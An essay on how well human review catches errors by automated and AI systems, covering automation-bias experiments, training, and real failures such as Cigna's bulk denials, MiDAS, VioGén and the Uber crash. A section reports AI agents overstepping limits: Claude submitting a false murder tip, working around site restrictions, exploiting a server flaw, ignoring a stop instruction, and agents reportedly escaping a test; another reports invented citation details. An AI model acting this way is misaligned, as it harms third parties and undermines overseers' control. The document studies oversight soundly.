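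Both groups also made many more mistakes by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. The cadets rejected correct advice 229 times and followed wrong advice only 20 times. Some of them may just have been confident in their first answer. Even so, a course that dealt only with automation bias would not have addressed most of their mistakes.

### Warnings

Warnings cost almost nothing, which may be why employers and regulators like them, but their record is poor. In Skitka's flight simulator, telling students to verify the aid's instructions didn't help, and teaching them about automation bias reduced only their commission errors. Warnings about other biases can fail too. The OECD describes a test in which telling people to ignore the halo effect, where one good quality affects how people judge someone's other qualities, did not change how they rated others.

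Warnings have worked better against persuasion. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk to a chatbot instructed to change their political views. Some first read a brief warning that people can prompt chatbots to persuade and that chatbots may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in their views by about half and didn't significantly reduce their general trust in generative AI.

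A person who knows that her whole conversation with a persuasive chatbot may be slanted can discount all of it. A reviewer such as the caseworker has a harder job, because she has to reject the 50 wrong recommendations and accept the 950 correct ones, and a general warning doesn't help her tell them apart. If the warning made her half as likely to follow any recommendation, she would reject hundreds of correct ones.

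### Knowing how a particular system fails

More specific knowledge could help her tell them apart. Suppose 20 of the 50 errors come from misread one-off payments, all in files that show a single large deposit. Before she knows this, she catches 60 percent of every kind of error, or 30 in total. Afterward, she checks the bank statement whenever she sees a large deposit and catches 19 of those 20. If she still catches 60 percent of the other 30 errors, her total rises to 37. Her false alarms needn't increase, because the statement shows whether the payment was misread.

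She could lose most of this gain if she spent so much time on large deposits that she caught only 40 percent of the other errors. Her total would then be 31, one more than before.

People who review AI outputs seem to want this kind of knowledge. In workshops held by Faas and colleagues, participants oversaw an AI system that graded students' tests. Most began by grading the tests themselves and comparing their grades with the AI's, so they still did the work the AI was supposed to save them. Some then proposed learning the system's strengths and weaknesses and checking only the tests where mistakes seemed likely or serious. They chose tests with full marks or none, tests with unusual answers, and tests where the AI's grade would make a student fail. These were sensible guesses, but a developer could have told them where the grader actually made errors.

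Knowing how reliable a system is may also affect people differently depending on their background. In Kahn and colleagues' study, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still being tested, while the young members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. A reliability figure in the manual may therefore not help staff much if they haven't learned what to do with it.

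The latest of the trials with doctors in Pakistan applied this idea to individual cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors saw only the recommendations, while the others also saw two warning cues. One cue was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The other was a score for how accurate each recommendation was likely to be, shown in green, amber or red like a traffic light. The researchers calculated this score by averaging ratings from three language models from different families.

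Doctors with the cues scored 7.6 points higher, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points. Since both groups had taken AI training, the cues must have added something the training had not, most likely by showing the doctors where to look.

The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The doctors' own judgement may not have improved, because a doctor who simply trusted the light over ChatGPT would also have done better. She would be relying on three other models, and if they made the same mistake as ChatGPT, she would see a reassuring light. It is also unclear from the overall score whether the cues made doctors doubt sound recommendations.

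Knowledge of one system's failures can go out of date quickly. Qazi and colleagues used GPT-4o in 2025 and ChatGPT-5.1 in the trial they posted a year later. A list of GPT-4o's typical errors might have been a poor guide to ChatGPT-5.1's. An office that trains its staff on a system's weaknesses has to repeat the training whenever the supplier changes the system, so it needs the supplier to report each change.

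### Practice on real failures

People appear to learn more from seeing a system fail than from being told that it might. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment in which 24 engineering students ran a spacecraft's simulated life support system. An automated aid announced faults, diagnosed them and recommended repairs. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, the aid worked perfectly for half of the students. For the others, it failed to announce two of ten faults, and the experimenter told them afterwards how many they had detected.

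In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly, then failed to announce one. It later failed to announce another, and it got the last diagnosis wrong.

| | Students who only heard a warning | Students who had also seen the aid miss faults |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first unannounced fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second unannounced fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three in four | About three in four |

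A warning alone left most students unprepared for the first failure, but they learned from it and had almost caught up with the better-prepared students by the second. Learning from a failure is harmless in a simulator, but in a real spacecraft or a benefits office, other people suffer the consequences.

Students in both groups were equally likely to accept the wrong diagnosis. Those who had seen the aid miss faults watched the system more closely for unannounced faults, but they did not check the aid's diagnoses more carefully. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the aid gave false diagnoses during training. Those students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but were no more watchful when the aid reported nothing wrong. So people seem to learn to distrust the specific function they saw fail. A caseworker who practises on payslips the software has misread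 may become very good at spotting those errors but no better at noticing that the software has ignored a disability payment.

The percentages are imprecise because each group had only about a dozen students. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports a similar effect in a larger experiment, in which 88 students did the same kind of task after being warned to cross-check every diagnosis. Half saw the aid make a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it made one at the end, 2 of those 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail.

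The improvement took little extra effort. Students who had seen a failure looked at 97 percent of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92 percent for the others, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how long they took. In the 2008 experiment, students who had seen failures did about a third more checking while nothing was wrong. However, neither team measured false alarms, which could be a drawback of the training. A trainee who sees two failures in ten may expect far more errors than she will meet at work, and start to find them where there are none.

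These experiments also don't show how long the effect lasts. The students in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment rated the aid much less trustworthy after its first failure, but their trust partly recovered over the next ten or so correct diagnoses. They still checked thoroughly two hours later, but a caseworker might see thousands of correct recommendations between training days.

Five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis at the end did so even though they had looked at every reading they needed. Four of those five seem to have taken in little of what they saw. Training that rewards people for opening the right screens could lead more of them to look at readings without taking them in.

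Feedback also helps in more realistic work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers fixed far more silent defects after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed.

### Experience without feedback

Passport officers compare faces every working day and have a strong incentive to do so accurately. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) tested 49 officers in Sydney, who had been in the job for more than eight years on average. Nearly all had taken a short course that taught them to compare faces feature by feature.

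In one test, the officers decided whether a photograph on a laptop showed the student standing at their desk. They wrongly accepted 14 percent of the false photographs and wrongly rejected 6 percent of the genuine ones. The test was easier than their normal work because the genuine photographs were only a few days old and the researchers had chosen each impostor from a small group of students, whereas a real fraudster can search for a lookalike.

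In another test, officers and students compared pairs of photographs. The officers took much longer but were no more accurate overall. They also did no better than the general population on a standard face-matching test. Length of service made no difference in any of the three tests.

None of this involved AI, but a later study did. When someone applies for an Australian passport, face recognition software searches existing passports for similar faces, in case the applicant already has one under another name. It returns a list of the closest matches, and an officer decides whether any of them is the applicant. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on lists of eight faces drawn from more than a million passports. Half of the lists contained the applicant, and participants had 18 seconds for each list.

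| Group | Number of people | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |
| Passport officers | 24 | 48.1% |
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |

The officers checked about 60 such lists a day at work, but they were no better at it than people who had never seen one. White and colleagues suggest this is because officers rarely find out whether their decisions were right. An officer who lets a fraudulent application through usually hears nothing more about it. The caseworker is in the same position if nobody tells her which of the recommendations she approved were wrong.

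When the applicant was not on the list, the specialists made about 25 percent fewer errors than the other participants. When the applicant was on the list, they were less likely to pick the wrong face, but just as likely to say that the applicant was absent. They were therefore no better than students at preventing fraudsters from getting through without any suspicion. But they wrongly flagged fewer honest people and were better at identifying the right match, which matters a great deal when perhaps one application in 400 is fraudulent.

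### Selection or training?

The seven specialists had more training than the ordinary officers, spent more of their day working with faces, worked alongside other experts and got feedback. They may also have been better at matching faces to begin with. White and colleagues' study can't separate these explanations, because nobody tested the specialists before they took the job.

Selection could explain much of the specialists' advantage. The officers' scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 15.9 points. If scores followed a bell curve and an office picked the best quarter of such a group, those officers would average about 68 percent, almost exactly what the specialists scored. This assumes that people score the same every time. If the correlation between one test and the next were 0.7, the best quarter would average about 62 percent when tested again, still 14 points above the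 whole group's average. Earlier research had found that differences in face matching ability are large and stable, and face recognition ability seems to be partly hereditary.

But the passport office had no formal selection process for these jobs. Some people may have become specialists or stayed in the role because they knew they were good at it, but that is a much cruder filter than picking the top quarter on a test. Other studies have found that feedback improves face matching, though White and colleagues describe the gains as modest. The specialists' advantage probably comes from both self-selection and feedback, but the data don't show how much each contributes.

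Employers have a stronger case for selecting good reviewers than for training them. A test takes less than an hour and identifies the better reviewers, whatever made them better. Some standard training methods, including one that taught people to classify face shapes, have failed when researchers evaluated them. The same may not apply to other kinds of oversight. Nobody knows whether the ability to catch an AI agent's dangerous commands is a stable talent, because each tester in Anthropic's permission study faced only one such command. Selection also doesn't help an office that won't be hiring anyone else.

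### Regular work without the AI

Occasionally working without AI might prevent the loss of skill that doctors showed after they began using AI in colonoscopy, but it is less likely to make people better at catching errors. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that simple practice doesn't cure complacency, and the passport officers' years of practice did not improve their accuracy.

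The spacecraft experiments support this. The students in Reichenbach and colleagues' study spent about four hours learning to find and repair faults by hand, and only those who passed a test could continue, so they all knew how to do the job without the aid. Even so, a fifth of those who had never seen the aid fail followed its wrong diagnosis. People need this skill to recognise an error when they check for one, but having it doesn't ensure they check.

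An office could combine unaided work with feedback, though this is a proposal rather than a finding. If the caseworker assessed twenty claims a week on her own and then compared her answers with the software's, every disagreement would reveal a mistake by either her or the software, and someone would have to establish which. This would take her time and probably cause few false alarms, although she might overrule the software more often when it was right if she became more confident in her own judgement.

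### Training in real offices

Most of this evidence comes from students, written cases and simulators. Little comes from real workplaces, particularly for civil servants and other administrators. Governments are investing in training anyway. The OECD reports that France has created comprehensive AI training programmes for public servants, especially managers and human resources staff. Elsewhere, it warns that civil servants may develop automation bias and calls for more research on how to use AI effectively.

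Studies of public sector training tend to examine whether staff can use AI productively. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) describes a course for civil servants in Brazil's Federal District. Staff from the health department's internal control office learned what generative AI could and couldn't do, then reorganised their work around the course. They required the responsible official to review every AI-drafted document before the head of the unit validated it. The paper reports productivity gains, but these could come from the course, the new AI tool or the reorganisation, and they don't measure how many errors the two reviews caught.

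Staff may not ask for the training that would improve oversight. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) describes a field experiment in which participants wanted more training in how to write prompts. That training might well improve the AI's output, but a caseworker who receives finished recommendations doesn't write prompts.

The people who make decisions about the public may be the hardest to reach with training. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey in several countries, found that frontline workers used generative AI at least as much as their colleagues but knew less about the rules for it. Staff in social welfare and housing used it less than others and worried most about bias. The survey recommends targeting training at these groups, having supervisors pass on the guidance, and attaching the guidance to the tools people use.

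An employer could run a much better test fairly simply. It could train half its caseworkers now and the other half in six months. In the meantime, it could put the same known errors into both groups' files and count how many errors each group catches and how many correct recommendations each rejects.

Even a course that passed this test could fail in some workplaces. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) found that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all shaped how staff in Polish job centres oversaw a profiling algorithm. Training mostly affects professionalism, so it could not have helped an adviser whose manager had forbidden her to change the categories the algorithm assigned.

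## What has happened where organisations relied on human review?

Experiments can count how many planted errors people catch, but nobody loses their income or their life when a participant misses one. Although court rulings, audits and press investigations measure less precisely, they show what reviewers had to work with in real jobs and who bore the consequences when a review failed.

### Doctors who did not open the file

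Many American states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. The news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum examined internal records from Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, to see how its doctors did this. Cigna keeps a list, called PXDX, of the tests and procedures it accepts for each illness. Software flags claims that don't match the list, and a company doctor then signs the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50 denials.

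Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims in this way, and one doctor rejected 121,000 of them. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, they would have needed 25,000 hours, which is more than 70 doctors working full time for those two months.

These reviewers had medical training and the authority to decide, but former employees said the reviewers saw no patient records. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had bone pain, and his doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D. A $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although it would have been hard to document one without a test. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test, and the company paid. Cigna estimated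 in one document that only 5 percent of patients would appeal.

Having doctors read each file might have cost Cigna more than the denials saved. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected that it would then refuse 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. Former executives said that processing a denial in the ordinary way could cost a few hundred dollars.

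Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was refused care. A former executive doubted this explanation because Cigna had previously been paying these claims. Nobody outside the company knows how many of the denials were wrong, and many may have been correct under the patients' policies. PXDX is just a list of matches, so the case is evidence about approving a computer's output in bulk, not about sophisticated AI.

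According to The Hospitalist, patients who sued Cigna in California argue that it broke state rules requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim, while Cigna says it uses the technology to verify coding. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed parts of the case but let the challenge to PXDX continue, without deciding whether Cigna had broken the law.

### Fraud findings with some staff involvement

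Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. It compared what claimants and employers had reported, and sent claimants a questionnaire when the two conflicted. If a claimant didn't reply in time, the system could find them guilty of fraud without anyone reviewing the case. The claimant could then have to repay the disputed benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount.

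A state review later found that about 93 percent of the fraud findings made by the computer system, MiDAS, were wrong (Michigan Public, 2016). That was a failure of automation, but the agency also used MiDAS with staff involved. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers roughly 28,000 cases that the computer identified and that had "some level" of staff involvement. Of the first 14,454 that the agency re-examined, it overturned 6,872, or 47.5 percent.

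The findings were wrong much less often when staff had taken part, but nearly half of those were still wrong. Staff involvement may not explain the whole difference, because the two groups of cases may have differed from the start.

In 72 percent of the reversals, the problem involved quarterly wages that the agency had averaged. Suppose someone earned $6,000 in January, lost the job, and claimed benefits in February and March. Spread over the 13 weeks of the quarter, those wages come to about $460 a week, so the person appears to have been working while on benefits. An employee who saw only the average would have accepted the computer's finding, though weekly payslips would have shown within minutes that it was wrong.

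The state also made money from the findings. Its fund for penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and the legislature took $10 million from it to help balance the budget. The income gave the state little reason to look for mistakes, though it doesn't prove that anyone told staff to confirm fraud.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and left them to trained staff. Two years later it was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Claimants also sued, and in 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that they could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. The state agreed to pay $20 million.

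### Police officers who could only raise the score

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer answers 35 questions about the case, and a program called VioGén turns the answers into a risk score. Women with high scores may get patrols near their homes, and those with low scores mostly get follow-up calls. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) explains that officers can raise a score but not lower it. This is a sensible restriction, because wrongly lowering a score could lead to a death, which is worse than the police time wasted by wrongly raising one.

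Officers leave VioGén's risk score unchanged about 95 percent of the time. Eticas takes this figure from a 2014 study. *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation reprinted in The Star, reports that officials gave the same figure a decade later. The figure doesn't show how many dangerous cases officers missed, just as the approval rate for an AI agent's requests doesn't show how many dangerous requests people approved. The Times also looked at judicial reports that gave the scores of 98 women who were later killed. VioGén had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk.

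One was Stefany González Escarraman, who went to the Guardia Civil, a national police force, near Seville in September 2016. The officers interviewed her for about five hours, so they weren't short of time. *La responsabilidad patrimonial del Estado por defectuoso control de la valoración* (Magro Servet, 2021) lists the evidence they had or could have found. A medical report recorded scratches on her neck and a bruise under her eye. Her husband, who said she had attacked him, had no injuries. An earlier complaint about threats with a knife had been withdrawn. She also said he had forced her to have sex.

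VioGén gave the lowest risk score to a woman who had filed a complaint against her husband. The next day a judge refused her a restraining order and cited the score. Five days after her complaint, her husband walked in on her interview at a municipal office for women, where staff saw her tremble and cry until she could barely speak. The office was in contact with the Guardia Civil on 10 October, but the officers did not change the score. Her husband killed her on 16 October.

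Spain's National Court held the Interior Ministry liable in 2020. It awarded €20,000 to each of the woman's parents and €70,000 to each of her two sons. The Council of State, which advises the government, had recommended rejecting the claim, but the court preferred the opinion of a dissenting member. The officers had completed the required forms, but the court objected to the assessment itself and said that police had to do more than collect data for an automated system.

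The dissenting opinion treated her death as proof that the low score was wrong, but a woman at low risk can still be killed. The injuries and the earlier complaint are much better evidence that the score was wrong, because the officers could have acted on them at the time.

Other officers work under worse conditions. A police union said that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims. In 2022 Lobna Hemid, whose husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack, was tired during questioning and wanted to go home to her children. The police did not interview her neighbours, who had heard her scream. She got a low score, which officers were free to change, and her husband killed her seven weeks later. Before her death, her brother-in-law had asked her lawyer for help, and the lawyer said the police wouldn't do anything because of the score.

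The ministry replied that homicide is too rare to predict accurately. About 0.03 percent of the 814,000 women who had reported violence since 2007 were killed after an assessment. Repeat attacks fell from 40 percent of cases to about 15 percent over 17 years. The ministry credits VioGén with helping to reduce the violence, though the fall could have many causes.

In January 2025 Spain's government announced a new version of the system that can no longer label a woman as facing no risk and requires police to enter more information, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The new protocol took effect on 30 June 2025 under Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), which also requires regular data protection training for staff who handle the records. Ministerio del Interior's *Sistema de seguimiento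 integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2026) lists four risk levels, from low to extreme. Removing the no-risk label reduces false reassurance somewhat but doesn't give an officer with 100 cases more time to question the neighbours.

### Screeners who noticed that scores were wrong

Review worked better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there answer calls about suspected child abuse or neglect and decide which reports to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, which software calculates from the county's records on the family. They can override the score, but they need a supervisor's approval to override the highest ones.

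Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a tool that scored risk to help them decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to miscalculate some of its inputs, so it sometimes showed the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the staff's decisions. The staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. They weren't ignoring the tool altogether, because their decisions had changed after the county introduced it.

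The staff had information that the tool lacked. They had spoken to the caller, so they knew what the caller had seen, how serious it sounded and how old the child was, while the score did not take the allegation into account. They could also look up the family's history, including facts that the faulty calculation had garbled. If the tool rated a family as low risk but the records showed several earlier investigations, a screener could see that something was wrong.

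The comparison is mainly with a corrected score, which may be wrong about a particular child. The study also can't establish which piece of information made a screener doubt the tool. But unlike the Cigna doctors, who saw only what the software had concluded, the screeners judged each case using evidence that had not passed through the software. The Guardia Civil officers near Seville also had evidence of their own, however, so having it isn't enough.

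### The driver of a car that drove itself

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself. Its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last few seconds in its 2019 report:

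| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | It changed the classification several times, and each time it discarded the record of her movement |
| 1.2 | It recognised an emergency, but its software held back any response for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alarm and began to slow down |
| 0.02 | Vasquez took hold of the steering wheel |

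Uber had built in the one-second delay to prevent needless braking. It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the car drove itself. The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The alarm came 0.2 seconds before the crash, too late for a human driver to react, so Vasquez could have helped only if she had already been watching the road.

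The Uber operator had repeatedly looked down, and a television show was streaming on her phone, though she maintained that she was only listening to it. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for a poor safety culture, weak supervision of its operators and a failure to guard against their complacency. The company had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. Its cars recorded the operators on video, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings.

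Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the nearest human can similarly absorb the blame when an automated system fails, even if that person had little control over the system. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which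 they rarely practised. Much of the public discussion afterwards was about the pilots' mistakes.

Green says oversight policies shift blame onto lower-ranking staff. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences decisions, similarly told the New York Times that VioGén gets the credit when it succeeds, but when it fails, people say that a human didn't monitor it properly.

### The case for blaming the operator

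Vasquez had more control than the term "crumple zone" implies. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. She could see the road through the windscreen and could brake at any time. Her whole job was to watch the road, and Herzberg's life depended on it. If operators faced no consequences for looking away, fewer would watch. Holding Vasquez responsible doesn't make Uber any less responsible.

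Of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out, she had causal power and access to the relevant information. Her self-control is doubtful, because few people can concentrate for hours on a car that nearly always drives itself correctly. But streaming television on a phone is different from letting one's mind wander, and I think she deserved some of the blame. Consistent with Elish's account, she was the only person to face criminal punishment, although the NTSB had found fault with decisions made well above her.

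Lawyers who file invented citations have much less excuse, because they can look up every case, have time to do so before filing, and can delete anything false. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* after they cited court decisions that ChatGPT had made up.

Human checks can miss subtle errors in AI output. In 2025, lawyers defending Anthropic against a copyright suit by music publishers gave Claude a link to a real article and asked it to format a citation for an expert witness's testimony. The Decoder's *Anthropic is forced to apologize after Claude undercuts its legal team* reports that Claude got the journal, year and link right but made up the article's title and authors. A manual check missed this and several other mistakes.

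The link led to a real article that supported the testimony, which may be why the citation seemed fine. To catch the errors, the reviewer would also have had to compare the title and names in the citation with those in the article. The publishers' lawyers, who had a strong reason to look for mistakes, found the errors. Anthropic called it an honest citation mistake, and its attorney had to apologise formally to the court. That seems fair, since the legal team controlled both the tool and the review of its output.

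### A false murder tip

On the night of 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One was a Philadelphia police page asking for information about an unsolved murder. Claude wrote in the page's form that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, and submitted the tip. The page didn't describe a suspect (Search Engine Journal, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

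No person had to approve what Claude sent. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The only human check left was reading the transcripts later.

That check was slow. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police nine days later. It had started reviewing transcripts in July, after OpenAI admitted that its agents had escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. Anthropic says that it began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. The false tip came from a different kind of task, and Anthropic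 took another nine weeks to find it. The process that had produced the tip kept running until then, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

The tip did no damage because the police website had marked it as spam, so it never reached investigators. Nobody has explained why.

Anthropic disclosed the tip on 9 October 2026 in a report on several kinds of unintended actions. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), the company described most of them as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task. For example, Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the server's code, and used it to run its own commands and finish the calculation.

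In another case, testers had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted several times because it expected one more confirmation page. Unlike an instruction to stop, a software block that only a person can lift doesn't depend on the agent recognising the last step, provided that the block covers the right action.

Anthropic said the incidents had minimal real-world impact and that Claude appeared to be making up example content rather than trying to deceive anyone. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the White House responded by saying AI companies must now notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models. Anthropic has cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations and built tools that automatically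 detect and block such behaviour.

There was no operator to blame, so the company had to answer for it, which was in one way an advantage. If a contractor had been clicking "approve" on hundreds of forms that night, they would probably have approved this one too, and might have received much of the criticism.

### What known failures hide

In most of these cases, the reviewers had the formal power to stop the error. Cigna's doctors could have refused to sign, the Guardia Civil could have raised the score, and Vasquez could have braked. An organisation can easily grant that kind of power and write it into a policy. The reviewers more often lacked independent evidence, or the time or motivation to use it.

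The organisations were also slow to learn that their review had failed, and outsiders usually brought the failure to light. Journalists obtained Cigna's records, opposing lawyers checked the citation, and a bereaved family sued the Spanish state. In Michigan, a member of Congress pressed for the review of old cases. Anthropic found the false tip itself, but went looking only after another company's incident.

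These cases became public because something went badly wrong, so they can't show how often human review fails. When a caseworker corrects a misread bank statement, the file is correct and no newspaper investigates it. The evidence from Allegheny exists only because a technical fault produced wrong scores that researchers could later recalculate.

Looking only at the failures can make VioGén's scores seem less informative than they were. Of 98 murdered women, 55 had negligible or low scores, but 83 percent of all active cases in 2024 had scores that low. If the scores had carried no information, about 81 of the 98 women would have come from that group. On this rough comparison, women with higher scores were nearly four times as likely to be killed, despite getting more protection. The officers' contribution is even harder to see, because if an officer raised a woman's score and the extra patrols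 kept her husband away, her case is recorded as one in which nothing happened.

Looking only at known cases can also make review seem better than it is. If 5 percent of Cigna's patients appeal, the wrong denials among the other 95 percent are never discovered. Of the 990 women killed by partners or former partners in Spain since 2007, 743 were never in VioGén because nobody had reported the violence to the police, so no reviewer could have helped them.

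## What makes human review more effective, and how can that be measured?

Lawsuits and press investigations reveal only some of the errors that reviewers miss, so an organisation has to measure its review to know how well it works. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Harm is slow to appear and hard to trace to one review, so organisations usually measure something easier.

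| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | The most errors a reviewer could have caught | Whether she rejected the right outputs |
| Override rate, with a second look at each override | What share of her overrides were justified | Errors she approved |
| Time per review | Reviews too short to be real | Whether a longer review found anything |
| Reviewer's confidence | Where she wants help | Whether she is right |
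| Seeded errors | What share of planted errors she catches | How she handles kinds of error that nobody planted |

The caseworker rejected 125 of 1,000 benefit recommendations and was right about 30 of them, so reviewing her rejections would show that 24 percent were justified. The 20 errors she missed are among her 875 approvals. A colleague who re-examined 100 of those approvals at random would find two or three of the errors on average, and would find none about 9 percent of the time.

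Review times are most useful at the extremes. Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds per claim shows that its doctors can't have examined the claims properly. But English mammogram readers sped up from 74 to 55 seconds per woman without missing more cancers, so faster review isn't necessarily worse. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviewers spend longer on more complex work and ask for more information when more is at stake. Both are better clues than the average time, though a reviewer can open a document without taking it in.

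Confidence is the least useful of these measures. Programmers who missed a silent defect usually rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

An organisation can measure the detection rate directly by seeding errors, because it then knows which outputs are wrong. It should also include outputs it knows are right, since otherwise a reviewer could score 100 percent by rejecting everything.

### Seeded errors at airports

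Airport screeners search X-ray images of bags for bombs, guns and knives, which passengers very rarely carry. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds prerecorded X-ray images of weapons to the images of 1 to 4 percent of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button and learns immediately whether it was a projected one. If it was, she inspects the image again with the projected weapon removed. If it wasn't, staff examine the bag itself.

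Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) that screeners at one European airport detected 88 percent of the projected weapons. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who detect too few to retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

The projections also make weapons appear more often, which should help screeners because people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. A screener's score therefore shows how well she does while the projections continue, and she might do worse if the airport switched them off.

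*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examined how much of a screener's score is luck, using about 1.2 million responses from 728 screeners over four years. The study split each screener's responses in half and compared the scores. With about 100 projected images per screener, reliability reached 0.7, meaning 70 percent of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and 30 percent from chance. This held only if the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them.

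A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for someone. Making a test k times longer changes its reliability from r to kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), and this formula fitted the airport's data. By this formula, the test would need about 170 images to reach a reliability of 0.8 and about 390 to reach 0.9.

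The scores also predicted results in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. An earlier study had found this link in one dataset but not in another, so the result is useful support for a method that airports had already relied on for years.

Seeded errors have to look real, and some of the projected weapons didn't. Screeners judged that 34 percent of the images looked artificial or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, then tested 83 screeners and found that weapons at odd angles to the rest of a bag's contents were easier to spot. The effect on scores was small, as they estimate that the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8 percent without those images instead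 of 11.7. CREST, a British security research centre, warns, however, that projected images may not yet look real enough to make threats seem more common.

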